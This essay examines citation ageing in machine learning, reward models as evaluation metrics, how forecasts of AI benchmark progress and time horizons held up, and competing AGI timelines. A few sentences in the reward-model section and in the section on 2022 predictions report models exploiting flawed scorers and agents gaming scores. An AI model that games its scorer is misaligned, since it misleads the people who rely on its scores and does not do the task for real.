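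If Chu and Evans are right, a field could have a very low median reference age while its canon and central ideas stay the same for decades. When electrical engineering published 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 16.7% of the citations. The remaining papers received about 83%, but they lost citations quickly as they aged.

The evidence for an actual slowdown is weaker. Chu and Evans measured citations, not discoveries, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes. Their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* raises the possibility that young fields try many directions, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. Field size still had an effect after they accounted for the passage of time, but that doesn't fully exclude this explanation. Longer reference lists could also lower the disruption figure, since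 an author with more room is more likely to cite both a paper and its sources. A field can also advance while its most-cited papers stay the same. In molecular biology, the same 1976 article has been the most cited every year since 1982, and Chu and Evans concede that nobody would call the field stagnant.

Machine learning fits some of the predictions in "Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" (Chu and Evans, 2021) but not others. The transformer was introduced in 2017 and took over the field while the number of papers was growing quickly, so the volume of papers didn't keep out an important new idea. But it spread as the paper describes for large fields, where the few papers that become classics do so almost at once. The paper's regression gives a median of nine years to reach the top 0.1% by citations in a small field and less than one year in a very large one.

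The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) finds the hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily check, and names deep learning as an example. The exception seems right for large gains, such as AlexNet's lead in 2012, which was obvious from the contest results. It's less convincing for small gains, which the re-tests show are easy to confuse with luck or bad tuning.

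Nine years later the transformer is still the main design, which could mean either that researchers are overlooking something better or that they haven't found it yet. Most published modifications to the transformer did no better than the original when someone re-tested them properly, which supports the second explanation, at least for changes to the existing design. The re-tests provide little evidence about radically different designs that few people have worked on.

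The measured gains show that machine learning as a whole has not slowed down, but the average paper may contribute less than it used to. NeurIPS received roughly 1,100 submissions for each point that the frontier gained on Epoch AI's capability index in 2021, and roughly 2,000 in 2026. The comparison is crude, since a point may be harder to gain now and companies don't publish much of their frontier work. ICLR submissions also rose by 68% between 2025 and 2026, according to Ellington and colleagues, but the index showed no matching jump.

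Growth in computing power could also hide a shortage of new ideas. By some estimates, it produced around half of the improvement in language models, and it would have produced that improvement even if reviewers had rejected every paper with unfamiliar ideas.

### Two literatures with the same problems

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training so that the good ones can be strengthened. An evaluation metric scores them so that researchers can tell how good the model is. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* argues that these are nearly the same job, but that the two groups of researchers seldom read each other's work. Citations between the two literatures made up less than 10% of the total, based on keywords in the cited papers' titles and abstracts. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other work on rewards and reinforcement learning.

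Both groups have therefore run into the same problems separately. A scorer may give higher scores to long or confident answers whatever their content, and a model trained to maximize a flawed scorer's ratings learns to exploit the flaw. Researchers had documented this with older metrics, when models learned to produce the right words without writing fluent sentences.

One experiment in the paper tests whether the neglected literature contained anything useful. The task was to pick the better of two translations in hard cases. The benchmark's developers had concluded that it needed more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tried any translation metrics. CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with only 550 million parameters, gave the following results.

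| Translation | CometKiwi (2022) | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |

The old metric was about as good or better for translations out of English, but clearly worse for translations into English. So reward-model researchers had overlooked a useful tool, but their own work was still worthwhile.

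In 2025, the work cited in reward-model papers was 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years in papers on evaluation metrics. The paper reporting these figures interprets the younger references as a sign that reward modelling is evolving quickly. That may well be true, but the reward-model literature was missing a three-year-old method that beat the best reward models on some tests. A fast-moving field would cite recent work, but so would a field that is rediscovering a neighbouring field's results.

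The low citation rate doesn't prove that ignorance caused the duplicated effort. Some older work is irrelevant to reward models because they have to judge many kinds of answers, while most metrics have a narrow purpose. Nobody has estimated how much time the separation wasted.

### When forgetting saves time

Researchers can't read everything, and skipping work that better methods have surpassed leaves more time for new ideas. Wahle and colleagues accept this but warn that too much forgetting leads people to reinvent concepts and methods. Singh and colleagues say that people mostly see the citation shifts after a transformative technology as beneficial, but they worry that the excitement can narrow what researchers read.

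Whether a field benefits from forgetting old work depends on how often that work is useful. If an old paper takes two hours to read and a useful one saves a team 500 hours of rediscovery, reading is worthwhile when more than one paper in 250 is useful. In computer vision, most papers on hand-designed features probably fell below that rate after 2012. In recommender systems, papers on nearest-neighbour methods were well above it, because a few hours spent tuning those methods would have shown several teams that their new ones didn't work.

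Holding on to old work also has drawbacks. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* warns against default methods and benchmarks that stay in wide use after they are out of date, and recommends that evaluation researchers switch to better models when they appear, as reward modellers do. If a field still scored translations by counting the words they share with a reference translation, its papers would cite older work, but its measurements would be worse.

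Citation counts can't show whether a field's forgetting is harmful. Singh and colleagues define harmful forgetting as failing to cite enough relevant good past work, and note that only an expert can judge what is "enough", "relevant" or "good". For methods that a computer can score, rerunning the old method is a more direct check, and this is becoming easy now that an AI model can write a strong rival method that runs in half an hour. Rerunning won't help with lessons that aren't methods, such as the ways a model learns to exploit its scorer, so researchers still have to read about those or rediscover them.

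## How well have forecasts of machine learning progress held up?

People who want to predict machine learning progress usually forecast benchmark scores or time horizons, because the age of references is a poor guide to how fast the field is advancing. Several groups made forecasts for specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check the forecasts. Generalist forecasters mostly expected too little progress. AI specialists have a more mixed record, and some expected too much.

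### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, launched a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. MATH has problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The third benchmark tested video recognition, and the fourth measured how accurately models label CIFAR-10 photographs that have been altered to fool them. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first set of forecasts with the results.

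| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were in the far upper tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasters both underestimated progress and were overconfident. They overestimated progress on only one benchmark, robustness to attack. Even in 2024, the record on that benchmark was only 74%, less than four points above their forecast for 2022.

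The MATH result depended on timing. It came from Google's Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text and released on the day the question closed. A day earlier the record was still about 7%, so the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. This probably made some of them look more confident than they were, but it can't explain the whole miss. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The actual 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

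Forecasts for the second year were better. Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023 in July 2022, after seeing Minerva. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information and got MATH roughly right, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

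The exact rules affected the MATH outcome too. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but that method used training data the contest didn't allow. If it had counted, Steinhardt's forecast would have been too low instead of slightly too high.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022, some of them experts on the subjects in question and others "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on many kinds of question. They forecast events and then tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the AI results that later occurred. (QuALITY is a reading-comprehension benchmark with long passages.)

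| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters' first answers on MATH were lower still. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, only five points above Minerva's score, which came out during the first round. The experts may have done better partly because more of them had heard about Minerva in time.

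The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't underestimating new technology in general. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

Across all 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the formula either. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which simple formulas predict well, so this is weaker evidence about AI questions than it sounds.

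### Forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
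|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

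The benchmark forecasts were quite good, but some respondents made theirs after much of the year's progress had already happened. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. Those gains were more than half of the year's eventual rise on each benchmark.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate. The survey's starting figure was out of date, as the actual rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But the forecast would have been too low even with the correct figure, because respondents typically expected revenue to grow two- or threefold and it grew 4.8-fold.

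Cotra came third of the 421 respondents. She answered a week before the o3 announcement. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she judged that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, overestimated the pace of progress on most measures. It predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this to 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than the scenario predicted.

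An overall grade like that depends heavily on what goes into it. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that AI's speed-up of research, which drives the scenario's later events, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Time horizons are also awkward to grade. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

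### Two forecasts of the time horizon

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, writes that the first reasoning models convinced many people that transformative AI was close, but that in the second half of 2025 their forecasts moved even further out than before.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, was among those who revised their forecasts. He had thought it plausible that developers would scale up reinforcement learning successfully enough for a model to reach a time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033.

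Greenblatt also predicted that the horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, that rate gives about 15 hours by 20 November 2026. Starting from METR's later estimate for GPT-5, which was 55% higher, it gives about 24 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours that day. Greenblatt's prediction was therefore somewhat low, though how low depends on which GPT-5 estimate is used.

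In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of that year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress might have been faster than the trend.

In March, Cotra wrote that this forecast already looked much too conservative. In February, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She now guessed that agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on similar tasks by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

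With a few weeks of the year left, Cotra's January forecast looks better than her later correction. METR's estimate of 27 hours is close to her original median and far from 100. But METR used new, harder tasks for that estimate, and the results aren't closely comparable with those on the old tasks. With a doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours in February would have grown to about 75 by late November, and even 5.3 hours, the bottom of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, would have grown to 33. Either the February estimate was far too high or an hour of the new tasks is harder for AI than an hour of the old ones. Cotra's correction may still turn out to be right for the old kind of task, but nobody has a reliable way to check.

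Her January forecast for Epoch AI's capability index is easier to score. She predicted 169 for the end of 2026, and the record in late October was 166, almost exactly on course.

In mathematics, AI advanced faster than these forecasters expected. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that AI would still be unable, at the end of 2026, to write from scratch a paper fit for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI systems were producing such papers by October. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize for each. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026. That doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong,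 but if the probability is spread evenly over the 15 years, each year gets only about 4%.

### 2027 or 2050?

The panel that Murphy and colleagues describe has continued to make forecasts. In April and May 2026 it considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the question defined as a commercially available system that

- outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job
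- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

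The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying through gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date at which experts think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived is in the late 2050s. (Combining medians in this way is only approximate.)

The AI Futures Project expects something similar about thirty years sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

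Some of the difference comes from the questions. A superhuman AI researcher has to be good at AI research and needn't be able to do a lawyer's job. The panel's question required a commercial product at a limited price, and it technically asked when most panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be well after it does. It also didn't exclude deliberate slowdowns. (The wording of the panel's questions has caused trouble before. *A major flaw* (2025) criticised an earlier one because even its slowest scenario for 2030 was close to AGI, which could have nudged answers towards fast progress.)

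But differences between the questions can't explain most of the gap between the forecasts. AI that automates all white-collar work would have to be at least as capable as the panel's definition of AGI requires, and the AI Futures Project gives it a higher probability by the end of 2027 than the panel gives AGI by 2039.

The larger disagreement is about how progress continues. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simple version of its reasoning for predicting when a company would rather do without its human software engineers than without AI for coding. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. The forecast assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, that *u* − 1 doubled every 5 months, and that *u* would be 20 at the milestone. So *u* − 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months,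 and puts the milestone in May 2028.

Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time closer to 3.6 months, which would move the date to November 2027. On the other hand, if *u* was only 1.04 in August, which Kokotajlo considered about the lowest plausible value, *u* − 1 would need almost nine doublings, and the milestone would move to spring 2030. The full model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research and so brings the next improvement sooner. With a strong loop, a superhuman AI researcher quickly leads to AI that can do other jobs, so the difference between the milestones hardly affects the date. Without a strong loop, other occupations could take decades longer.

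The group moved its forecast to 2027 mainly because METR found that AI was probably speeding up progress at Anthropic. Most of the evidence for that finding isn't public. The group calculated the current speed-up from AI at 1.7 times. In August, even its most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues then tried several methods, which mostly put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on data about the same company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

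The panel gave its answers about six months before METR's report, so it may since have moved closer to the AI Futures Project. However, the panel's forecasts of time horizons suggest that the disagreement isn't only about recent news. The time horizon here is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every 7 months. At that pace the horizon would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert's date for 8 hours was 2030. The experts as a group seem to expect a sharp slowdown after 2026, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. The forecast for 2026 soon looked too low, because on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

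### Do forecasters consistently expect too little?

If forecasters are well calibrated, the probability they give to results at least as good as the actual one should average about 50%. On the four AI questions from the 2022 tournament, it averaged 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would average 24.6% or lower about one time in 25, and 9.7% or lower about one time in 1,000.

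The four results aren't independent, since better language models raise scores on all of them. Both the MATH and MMLU records that Steinhardt checked in 2023 relied on GPT-4. If the four results were perfectly correlated, the chances would be about one in four for the experts and one in ten for the superforecasters. The right figures are somewhere between these and the ones that assume independence, so the tournament is decent evidence that superforecasters were biased towards slow progress and weak evidence that experts were.

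When forecasting record scores, even unbiased forecasters would make most of their largest errors by guessing too low, because a record can't fall. The record on MATH was already 6.9%, so the 12.7% forecast could have been too high by at most about 6 points but too low by as much as 87.

People also tend to revisit forecasts that failed or succeeded dramatically, and few write about one that was off by a few points. Steinhardt's first review is still famous because of MATH, and Cotra called her March post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Striking successes get attention too, as in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo about an earlier scenario.

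Scoring every question on a platform avoids that problem. Open Philanthropy's (2023) review of AI questions on Metaculus cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred. The analysis predates the surprises on MATH and MMLU, so it doesn't show that the crowd still expects too much progress, but it counts against a permanent bias toward expecting too little.

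Forecasting errors seem to depend on the forecaster and the subject. Superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of AI progress were too low, while the 2025 forecasts of people who follow AI closely were too high about as often as too low. Forecasts about mathematics have mostly been too low, but those about robustness to attack and SWE-bench Verified were too high.

These results don't show whether 2027 or 2050 is the better guess. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risks. The panel's date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks is a more useful test, because the AI Futures Project's view implies a much earlier date and METR can measure which is right.

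## What should a forecaster conclude from fast progress and short-lived references?

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. This result seems odd for machine learning, where the methods that produced the older part of a trend are often obsolete before the newer part begins.

### How a trend can outlast its methods

The usual explanation is that a smooth trend is the sum of many S-shaped curves. A new method brings small gains at first, then large ones as researchers learn to use it, and then levels off. If the next method arrives before the current one levels off, the total keeps rising. Hendrycks and Woodside mention this idea in their 2022 account of the field.

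Suppose each method eventually doubles the time horizon three times, and a new method arrives every 21 months. The horizon then doubles every 7 months on average, however many methods come and go. Each method's contribution, counted in doublings, could follow the curve

*H*/(1 + e^(−(*t* − *t*₀)/*s*))

where *H* is the method's total gain, *t*₀ is the date when it has delivered half of that gain, and *s* sets how gradually the gain arrives. If the methods arrive *T* months apart, the average slope of the total is *H*/*T*.

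The total looks smoother when the curves overlap more. If a method takes *T* months to go from 10% to 90% of its gain, the slope stays between 0.8 and 1.2 times its average, and few datasets are precise enough to show this variation. If a method takes half as long, the slope varies between 0.2 and 2.2 times its average, and the trend looks like a staircase.

The explanation assumes that new methods keep arriving at the same intervals and that each multiplies performance by the same factor, but either assumption may not hold. If the gap between methods grew from 21 months to 36, the doubling time would grow from 7 months to 12. Object detection had a similar slowdown, nearly stalling until researchers borrowed a design from language models.

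A trend that depends on a few big inventions should also be uneven. If methods arrive at random, the number that arrive in a given period typically varies by the square root of the number expected, which is 25% when 16 are expected and 100% when only one is. Yet Gundlach and colleagues traced most of a decade's efficiency gains in language models to two changes. The trend's smoothness therefore probably owes more to steadily growing training budgets, which also made the transformer more valuable each year, than to a regular supply of inventions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted in August 2025 that progress that year had involved no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. A forecaster who extends the trend is largely betting that budgets will keep growing.

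Whether a trend looks straight also depends on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores may show only that one model is better than another, not how much better. You can turn any rising series into a straight line by rescaling the vertical axis, then describe that line as a sum of S-curves. The S-curve explanation therefore fits almost any past trend and is a weak reason to expect the trend to continue. A trend line is better evidence if somebody drew it in advance, on a fixed scale, and later results fell on it.

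### Two predictions from 2022

Hendrycks and Woodside predicted in 2022 that reinforcement learning was due for the kind of upheaval that AlexNet had caused in computer vision. Getting reasonable results still required careful tuning of many settings, and large models had not yet transformed the field. Its researchers also often assumed that the present situation contains everything relevant about the past, which language researchers had already stopped assuming. Hendrycks and Woodside warned that safety methods designed for reinforcement learning might become obsolete, and thought that safety work on deep learning in general was a better bet.

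They were right that large models would transform reinforcement learning. Researchers used to train a game-playing agent from scratch, so it began by acting at random. Developers of reasoning models start with a language model that can already read a problem and make a plausible attempt at it, so training can strengthen abilities the model already has. The change had begun before the prediction, since in early 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

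But the old methods survived, unlike hand-designed vision features. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017. The new approach was also still hard to use, judging by the re-tests in which changing the random seed moved a small model's score by up to 15 points. One of the main safety problems remained too. Game-playing agents used to find ways to score points without playing the game properly, and METR's staff still check language models' results for the same behaviour. Anyone who studied that problem in 2022 learned something lasting, even if their particular fix was useless by 2025.

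Basing a forecast on either kind of training alone would have been a mistake. In September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6 points and rising by 6 points a year. Extending it gives about 145 for late October 2026, but the actual record was 166. The 21-point gap equals a year and a half of progress at the faster rate. Greenblatt made the opposite mistake when he thought scaling up reinforcement learning might bring an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025.

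Still, a forecaster who ignored methods had no particular reason to expect faster progress after 2024. Knowing about a promising method can justify forecasting a wider range of outcomes, especially on the high side. It's much harder to know when the method will improve results and by how much.

The other prediction was that datasets outlive methods. ImageNet, from 2009, outlasted nearly every technique that people first tried on it, because a set of labelled photographs doesn't depend on how a program labels them. But a dataset stops being useful as a test once models solve it, and for frontier models this now happens very quickly.

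METR's task set is a good example. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took human contractors 8 hours or less. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but by March Cotra was already calling the set nearly saturated. The transformer, by contrast, is still in use at the frontier, where it has outlived many of the datasets.

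Replacement benchmarks are also getting more expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about a hundred thousand dollars. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. If the tasks have to get longer as fast as the models improve, the cost of human attempts will also double every few months. Forecasters may therefore lose the measure they are extrapolating while models are still improving.

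### Old results about new models

The models tested in published studies of what AI can do have often been overtaken by the time a forecaster reads about them. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) calculated the age of the newest model tested in each of 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age was 281 days, or about nine months, and the middle half of the ages fell between 75 and 478 days.

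Publishing through a journal accounts for much of the delay. The median delay was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. However, one journal article came out three days after acceptance, and its newest model was already about 287 days old. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 tested no model less than 455 days old. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the models had a public successor by the time the study appeared. Only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model.

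The faster models improve, the more the delay matters. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they double 2.5 times in nine months, so the best models at publication have a horizon 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as long as that of the best models nine months earlier.

| Age of the newest model tested | Gap if horizons double every 7 months | Gap if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (median preprint) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
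| 9 months (median of all 40) | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 13 months (median journal article) | 3.6 times | 12 times |

These gaps hold only if the studies tested the best models of their day on work like METR's software tasks. Many of the studies were about medicine or education, where a newer model may do only slightly better. On the other hand, Iacono counted only the newest model in each study, even when most of the analysis used older ones.

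Iacono chose the 40 studies by hand for variety, with help from an AI model, and coded them alone, so we can't tell from this sample how common the problem is. But the figures are consistent with Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of more than 18,000 records. Iacono reports that the audit found a substantial gap between the models researchers tested and the best ones available, and many papers that drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

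Iacono also warns against discounting every old study. One that is 500 days old can still be the best evidence on its subject. Scores, rankings and statements that AI can't do something are the most likely to go out of date. A pattern of errors may persist even when the score improves, and findings about how much students trust a chatbot, or how a hospital fits one into its routine, may hold for years. Even a 20-day-old benchmark result can mislead if nobody reports which tools the model had.

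For forecasting, reported failures go out of date sooner than reported successes. The best models of 2026 can almost certainly do any task that a 2025 model could do, but a 2025 model's failure at a task is little evidence about whether they can do it. A literature review that counts both kinds of result equally will underestimate current models, and the error will grow as progress speeds up.

Sometimes nobody can check an old result because the company has retired the model. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific language models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 41.6% of these mentions, the model's retirement date, past or announced, fell within two years of the paper's publication. In 2.9%, the company had already retired the model when the paper came out.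 Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 months after releasing it, and a third of the papers that named it appeared after the withdrawal.

The 41.6% will probably rise. Wolfrath and colleagues assumed that models with no announced retirement date would stay available, including GPT-4o, the second most common model in their data. Models with downloadable parameters can stay available because anyone can keep a copy, but they made up only 12% of the mentions.

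Retiring old models also makes trends harder to measure. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had evaluated before, partly because some were no longer available. Its long-run trend therefore combines old estimates for early models with new estimates for later ones. Every future revision will have the same problem unless companies keep old models available to researchers.

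### Small differences in the growth rate

In late 2025, the best model METR had tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 5 hours. To extrapolate, a forecaster multiplies this by 2^(*m*/*d*), where *m* is the number of months ahead and *d* is the doubling time in months. The 7-month doubling time comes from a fit to all models since 2019. Fits to more recent models have given about 4 months, and METR's latest figure is 3.6 months.

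| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 9 hours | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| 4 months | 14 hours | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| 3.6 months | 16 hours | 50 hours | 508 hours |

Shortening the doubling time from 4 months to 3.6 raises the one-year forecast by 26% and the two-year forecast by 59%. Published doubling times are uncertain by much more than that. METR's fit to models since 2023 gave 131 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 107 to 161 days. For late 2026, a doubling time of 107 days gives a forecast of 53 hours, and 161 days gives 24 hours.

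The starting point is also uncertain. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. After a year, the slow 7-month trend would reach 40 hours from the top of that interval, while the fast 3.6-month trend would reach only 29 hours from the bottom. So even a perfect measurement a year later might not have shown which trend was right.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. They measured these on METR's new, harder tasks, so comparing them with the 5 hours of a year earlier mixes the models' progress with the change of tasks. That comparison gives a doubling every 4.9 months, which is slower than the 3.6 months in the same report.

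The 27-hour estimate is also uncertain. If it is off by a factor of up to 2.3, the kind of error ErnestScribbler tested for, the true value could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, a range that includes all three forecasts in the table. In the same reanalysis, accounting for people's failed attempts raised METR's horizons by 28–47%. To find out which rate was right, METR would have to run the models of late 2025 and late 2026 on the same long tasks, with enough successes and failures from each model to estimate its horizon precisely.

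The kind of task can matter more than a year of progress. When Opus 4.6's measured horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra thought agents could already do some extremely well-specified jobs that would take a person more than a hundred hours, such as writing a compiler.

Ordinary work seems to be much harder for AI than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons at an 80% success rate with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. Extrapolating from the capability index gave frontier models a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real tasks and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared benchmark and real-task horizons for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

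Some of this gap may come from how the comparison was made. The benchmark horizons were converted from index scores rather than measured directly, and critics told Naam that some real requests are impossible. But it would take many impossible requests to explain a 33-fold gap.

If the gap stayed at 33 times, the horizon for real work would be five doublings behind the benchmark, or 18 months at the current rate, and would grow just as quickly. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because from June to October 2026 OpenAI's horizon for internal work grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, forecasters will learn little from benchmark trends about when AI can do a given job. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish that the gap is growing, but forecasters should want more data of this kind.

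### Could the age of references give early warning?

Benchmarks saturate and models disappear, so a forecaster might hope to learn from citations, which are public and go back decades. If researchers suddenly stopped citing older methods, that could be a sign that something better had arrived.

In the past, the age of references has not been a good early sign of faster progress. References in machine learning papers got younger mostly before 2018, and their age levelled off between 2020 and 2022. Anyone watching it would have seen nothing unusual just before models began to improve faster in 2024. When new methods did change what people cited, the change in citations came later. AlexNet won its contest in 2012 and word2vec appeared in 2013, but references in language-processing papers only began to get younger after 2014.

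Such a delay is hard to avoid, because other researchers have to read about a method, run experiments with it and write a paper before the method shows up in reference lists. If that takes a year, time horizons will have grown tenfold by then at the current rate. By contrast, testers can measure a new model within days of its release.

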